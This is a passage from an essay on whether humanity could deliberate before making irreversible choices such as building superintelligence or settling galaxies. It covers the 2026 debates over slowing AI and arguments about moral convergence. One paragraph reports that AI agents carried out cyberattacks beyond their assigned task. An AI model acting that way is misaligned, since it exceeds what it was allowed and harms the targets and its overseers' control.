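Rival powers might be able to enforce a narrow ban without a world government. MacAskill suggests that two countries could build AIs that enforce a treaty on both of them, if each could inspect the other's machines. Finnveden and colleagues add that an institution could resist all change except from a few approved sources, such as votes or moral reflection. People could then fix the procedure without fixing the answer. However, they would have to tell the enforcers how to distinguish reflection from propaganda, and Baum's work on manipulating society's values shows how hard that is.

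Dai doubts that more time is the main thing people need. He thinks humans are bad at philosophy, don't realise how bad they are, care too much about status and are easy to manipulate. Early in a reflection, people could settle on a mistaken view or stop too soon out of overconfidence, so he doesn't think they can secure the process until they have corrected most of these flaws. Ord agrees with much of this but would still deal with the immediate dangers first, because he expects most traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice them. Both want the reflection to happen before anyone builds superintelligence.

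### The delays under discussion in 2026

The political debate in 2026 was about much shorter delays. In September, Amodei (2026), the head of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI capabilities should improve more slowly so that work on preventing the risks could catch up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his two main reasons: AI systems had begun to help build their successors, and OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that went beyond their assigned task. Amodei thought that "an extra year or two" spent on making AI act as people intend could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

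Dario Amodei proposed independent evaluators inside AI companies, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordination between governments. Companies would keep training models, and he insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. A 2023 open letter, which Amodei did not sign, had asked for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4.

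President Trump refused to slow down. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes him saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) sets out principles for legislation and argues that the size of the risk depends on people's choices. He still opposes stopping or pausing AI development, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that making the risk very small would take many years. Because the American lead over China is much shorter than that, Lifland thinks an international agreement is probably necessary, and wants to pause AI research as soon as possible while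 governments negotiate one. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

| Proposal | What people would slow or stop | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter of 2023 | Training models more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months |
| Amodei, September 2026 | The pace at which AI capabilities improve | A year or two |
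| Lifland, December 2026 | AI research, followed by an international slowdown | Many years |
| Ord's long reflection | Radical steps such as superintelligence or settling the galaxy | Ideally thousands of years |

The first three proposals are meant to make AI safe, and none gives people time to decide what to do with the stars. Two years is one five-thousandth of a 10,000-year reflection, but a short delay could still matter a great deal, because people who lose control of a superintelligence won't get to deliberate at all. MacAskill lists slowing the intelligence explosion, preventing autocracy and governing space among the ways to keep humanity's options open.

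Trump's refusal suggests that governments are less likely to hold back for centuries. It is weaker evidence about a ban on intergalactic probes, because such a ban would not reduce any company's profits or any country's lead any time soon.

### Why agreement so far proves little

If the choice does stay open, deliberation will succeed only when most people with power agree on an answer, are right about it, and care enough to act on it. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill examine whether this would happen under good conditions. A surprising number of people who read drafts thought that even a global dictator would probably work out what was valuable and bring it about, but Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt it.

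Nearly everyone today values health, wealth and freedom, but this agreement could end once people can design whole minds, as the example of the happiness machines showed. People also have reasons to hide unusual views, or to change them. The Mormon Church defended polygamy until it came under intense pressure from the American government. In 1890 its president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

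A further problem is that people have done very little moral reflection so far, and their views may diverge as they do more. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to two people walking from the same spot, who are bound to be close together after ten metres but may not be after 100 miles. If their directions differ by one degree, they will be 17 centimetres apart after ten metres and nearly three kilometres apart after 100 miles.

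How far people drift apart depends on whether anything pulls them back together. If two people start together and each take steps of equal length in random directions, they will typically be about 14 steps apart after 100 steps and about 1,400 apart after a million. Now suppose each also moves 1% of the way back towards a common point at every step, as might happen if better arguments tended to win. They would stay about ten steps apart however long they walked. Even a weak pull prevents endless drift, but it might not bring people close enough to agree on what to build.

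Past moral progress may not be evidence of such a pull, even though most societies have rejected slavery and many have moved towards democracy and equal rights. People today judge this progress by modern values, and history would look like progress towards whatever values people used to judge it. Moorhouse and MacAskill give three explanations for these changes that don't depend on moral truth. Liberal values may have spread by luck, and might not have done so if Germany had won the Second World War. They may suit industrial economies, in which case they could fade once human labour has no economic value. Or countries may have grown more alike because this made trade easier and war less likely.

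Whether there has been progress also depends on the values used to judge it. By 2025 people were slaughtering over 70 billion land animals a year in factory farms, which didn't exist in 1900. A total utilitarian might also regret that families have become smaller. If American women had gone on having at least four children each, over a billion people would now be enjoying life in the United States.

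Even if the progress is real, whatever caused it may not work on the remaining problems. Oppressed people have often won their rights by protesting, striking and persuading others. Chickens and people who don't exist yet can't do that. Engineers could also design digital minds that never complain.

### What better advisers could settle

Bostrom compares the greatest human philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, because he thinks they can barely do philosophy. Superintelligent AI could presumably do it much better. It could settle factual disputes, such as what would happen if a country legalised euthanasia, and point out mistakes in reasoning that people would recognise once shown. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that each person could eventually run billions of simulations of how their views would develop over millions of years.

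Deliberation would produce agreement only if factual and logical mistakes caused most of the disagreement. People with different starting points, or different ideas of what counts as good reasoning, could still reach different conclusions without making mistakes. They might also restrict the advice they receive, as politicians do when they choose advisers who share their outlook.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think many people wouldn't follow the advice anyway. They imagine someone buying a birthday present for a partner. After countless years of reflection, the buyer might no longer be able to justify caring more about the partner than about a stranger, but that is hardly a reason to cancel the present. Explaining the argument might not help either, as it could be like trying to convince a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE that online privacy matters.

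Greater wealth could make people more generous, since they would run out of things to buy for themselves. Today's billionaires are weak evidence for this. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires hold about $16 trillion in total, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. Over time, patient altruists might come to own more than everyone else because they save more. But patient people can also have selfish or mistaken aims, and the important decisions might come before the altruists' savings have grown.

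### If there are moral truths, and if there are not

*Moral realism* is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If it is correct, people who reason well could converge on the truth, as mathematicians do. But the truth might be very strange, and people might not like it. If believing a moral truth automatically motivates people to act on it, they may avoid learning truths that would demand great sacrifices. If it doesn't, they may accept the truth and carry on as before, like someone who believes they ought to give to charity but never does.

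*Anti-realism* denies that there are such truths. On one version, the right outcome is whatever a person would want after thinking in the way they approve of. This makes it easier for the person to be motivated by the answer, because it comes from what they already care about. But people will find it much harder to agree, since they start with different preferences and may also disagree about how to reflect. For example, one person may trust strong intuitions where another prefers simple theories.

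Even if two people both became classical utilitarians, they would still have to agree on every question that "maximise pleasure" leaves open. Suppose there are 50 such questions and they have a 95% chance of agreeing on each. If the questions are independent, they have less than an 8% chance of agreeing on all of them. In practice the answers would be connected, so the chance would be higher, but Moorhouse and MacAskill compare relying on shared human preferences to expecting two people to pick the same needle from an astronomical haystack.

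A commenter on Dai's post argues that people could be wrong about their values even without moral realism. A student might train for ten years to become a doctor because it makes their parents proud, then hate the job. Similarly, someone might decide that happiness is all that matters, send out probes to fill the universe with hedonium, and become hedonium themselves before they could discover their mistake. The commenter would prefer to move forward a little, see what happens and then think again. That seems sensible but is hard to combine with a strict ban on irreversible steps, because even a small trial around one star would use up planets and create minds that somebody would have to look after.

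### The best case for convergence

Convergence is most plausible if it results from facts about the world rather than from human nature. The arguments for the correct view might be much stronger than those for its rivals, or the value of an experience might be obvious to whoever has it. Someone in agony, for example, knows without argument that agony is bad. If all conscious beings can learn about good and bad in this way, humans, aliens and conscious AIs could reach the same conclusions from very different starting points.

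This argument better explains why people would agree that agony is bad than why they would agree on what to do with the galaxies. Learning that a pleasure is good doesn't show that anyone should fill twenty billion galaxies with it, or that nothing else matters. A human might also be unable to have the best experiences and remain the same person, much as a bat couldn't find out what it is like to be human and remain a bat. And if engineers altered someone's mind to let it feel a new kind of bliss, it would be hard to tell whether the person had learned something or the engineers had simply changed that person's opinion.

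Ord relies more on history. He points out that few of the people behind past moral progress had the freedom to think about such questions, and that those few were often isolated from one another. He expects people to reach an answer if they remove the traps and allow enough time. Finnveden and colleagues also think every institution that took philosophy seriously might end up behaving in much the same way. In that case, only institutions that forbade some kinds of thinking could lock in different values, which would make open inquiry the most important thing to protect.

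A pull of this kind would presumably act on aliens and AIs too. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore doubt the common view that humans would eventually agree with each other but not with other minds. They think it more likely that either a wide range of minds would converge or hardly any would. Their reasoning depends on only a narrow range of futures being very good. If a future only had to be roughly right to be very good, shared human nature might be enough to lead people to one.

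### If people never agree

Reflection could still be useful even if it ended in disagreement. People would have corrected many factual mistakes, and each group would know better what it wanted before it traded with the others.

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that people should mostly act as if convergence were possible, rather than seek power because nobody else would use the galaxies as they wished. They give an example in which views never converge and someone with a billionth of the world's power multiplies it by a hundred. This raises the value of the future from a hundred-millionth to a millionth of what it would be if that person controlled everything. If views would instead converge, and a surviving humanity would achieve 10% of the possible value, then raising the chance of survival from 80% to 80.001% would add as much. They think a person who devoted their life to the problem could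 do better than that.

The argument is convincing for someone with very little power, but less so for a government that could increase its share of the world's power from 10% to 20%. If views never converge and value grows in proportion to power, the government would gain a tenth of everything it could want. If views do converge, it would have to raise the value of the future by ten percentage points to do as much good. The people best placed to end the deliberation early may therefore have the strongest reason to do so.

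Lasting disagreement would also make the wait hard to end. If nobody may use the galaxies until everyone agrees, and views keep drifting apart, the galaxies will stay empty. Preservationists such as Rolston would then get what they wanted without persuading anyone. People could avoid this by agreeing in advance that each group will receive a share after, say, 10,000 years. But any group happy with its share could then refuse every compromise and wait for the deadline.
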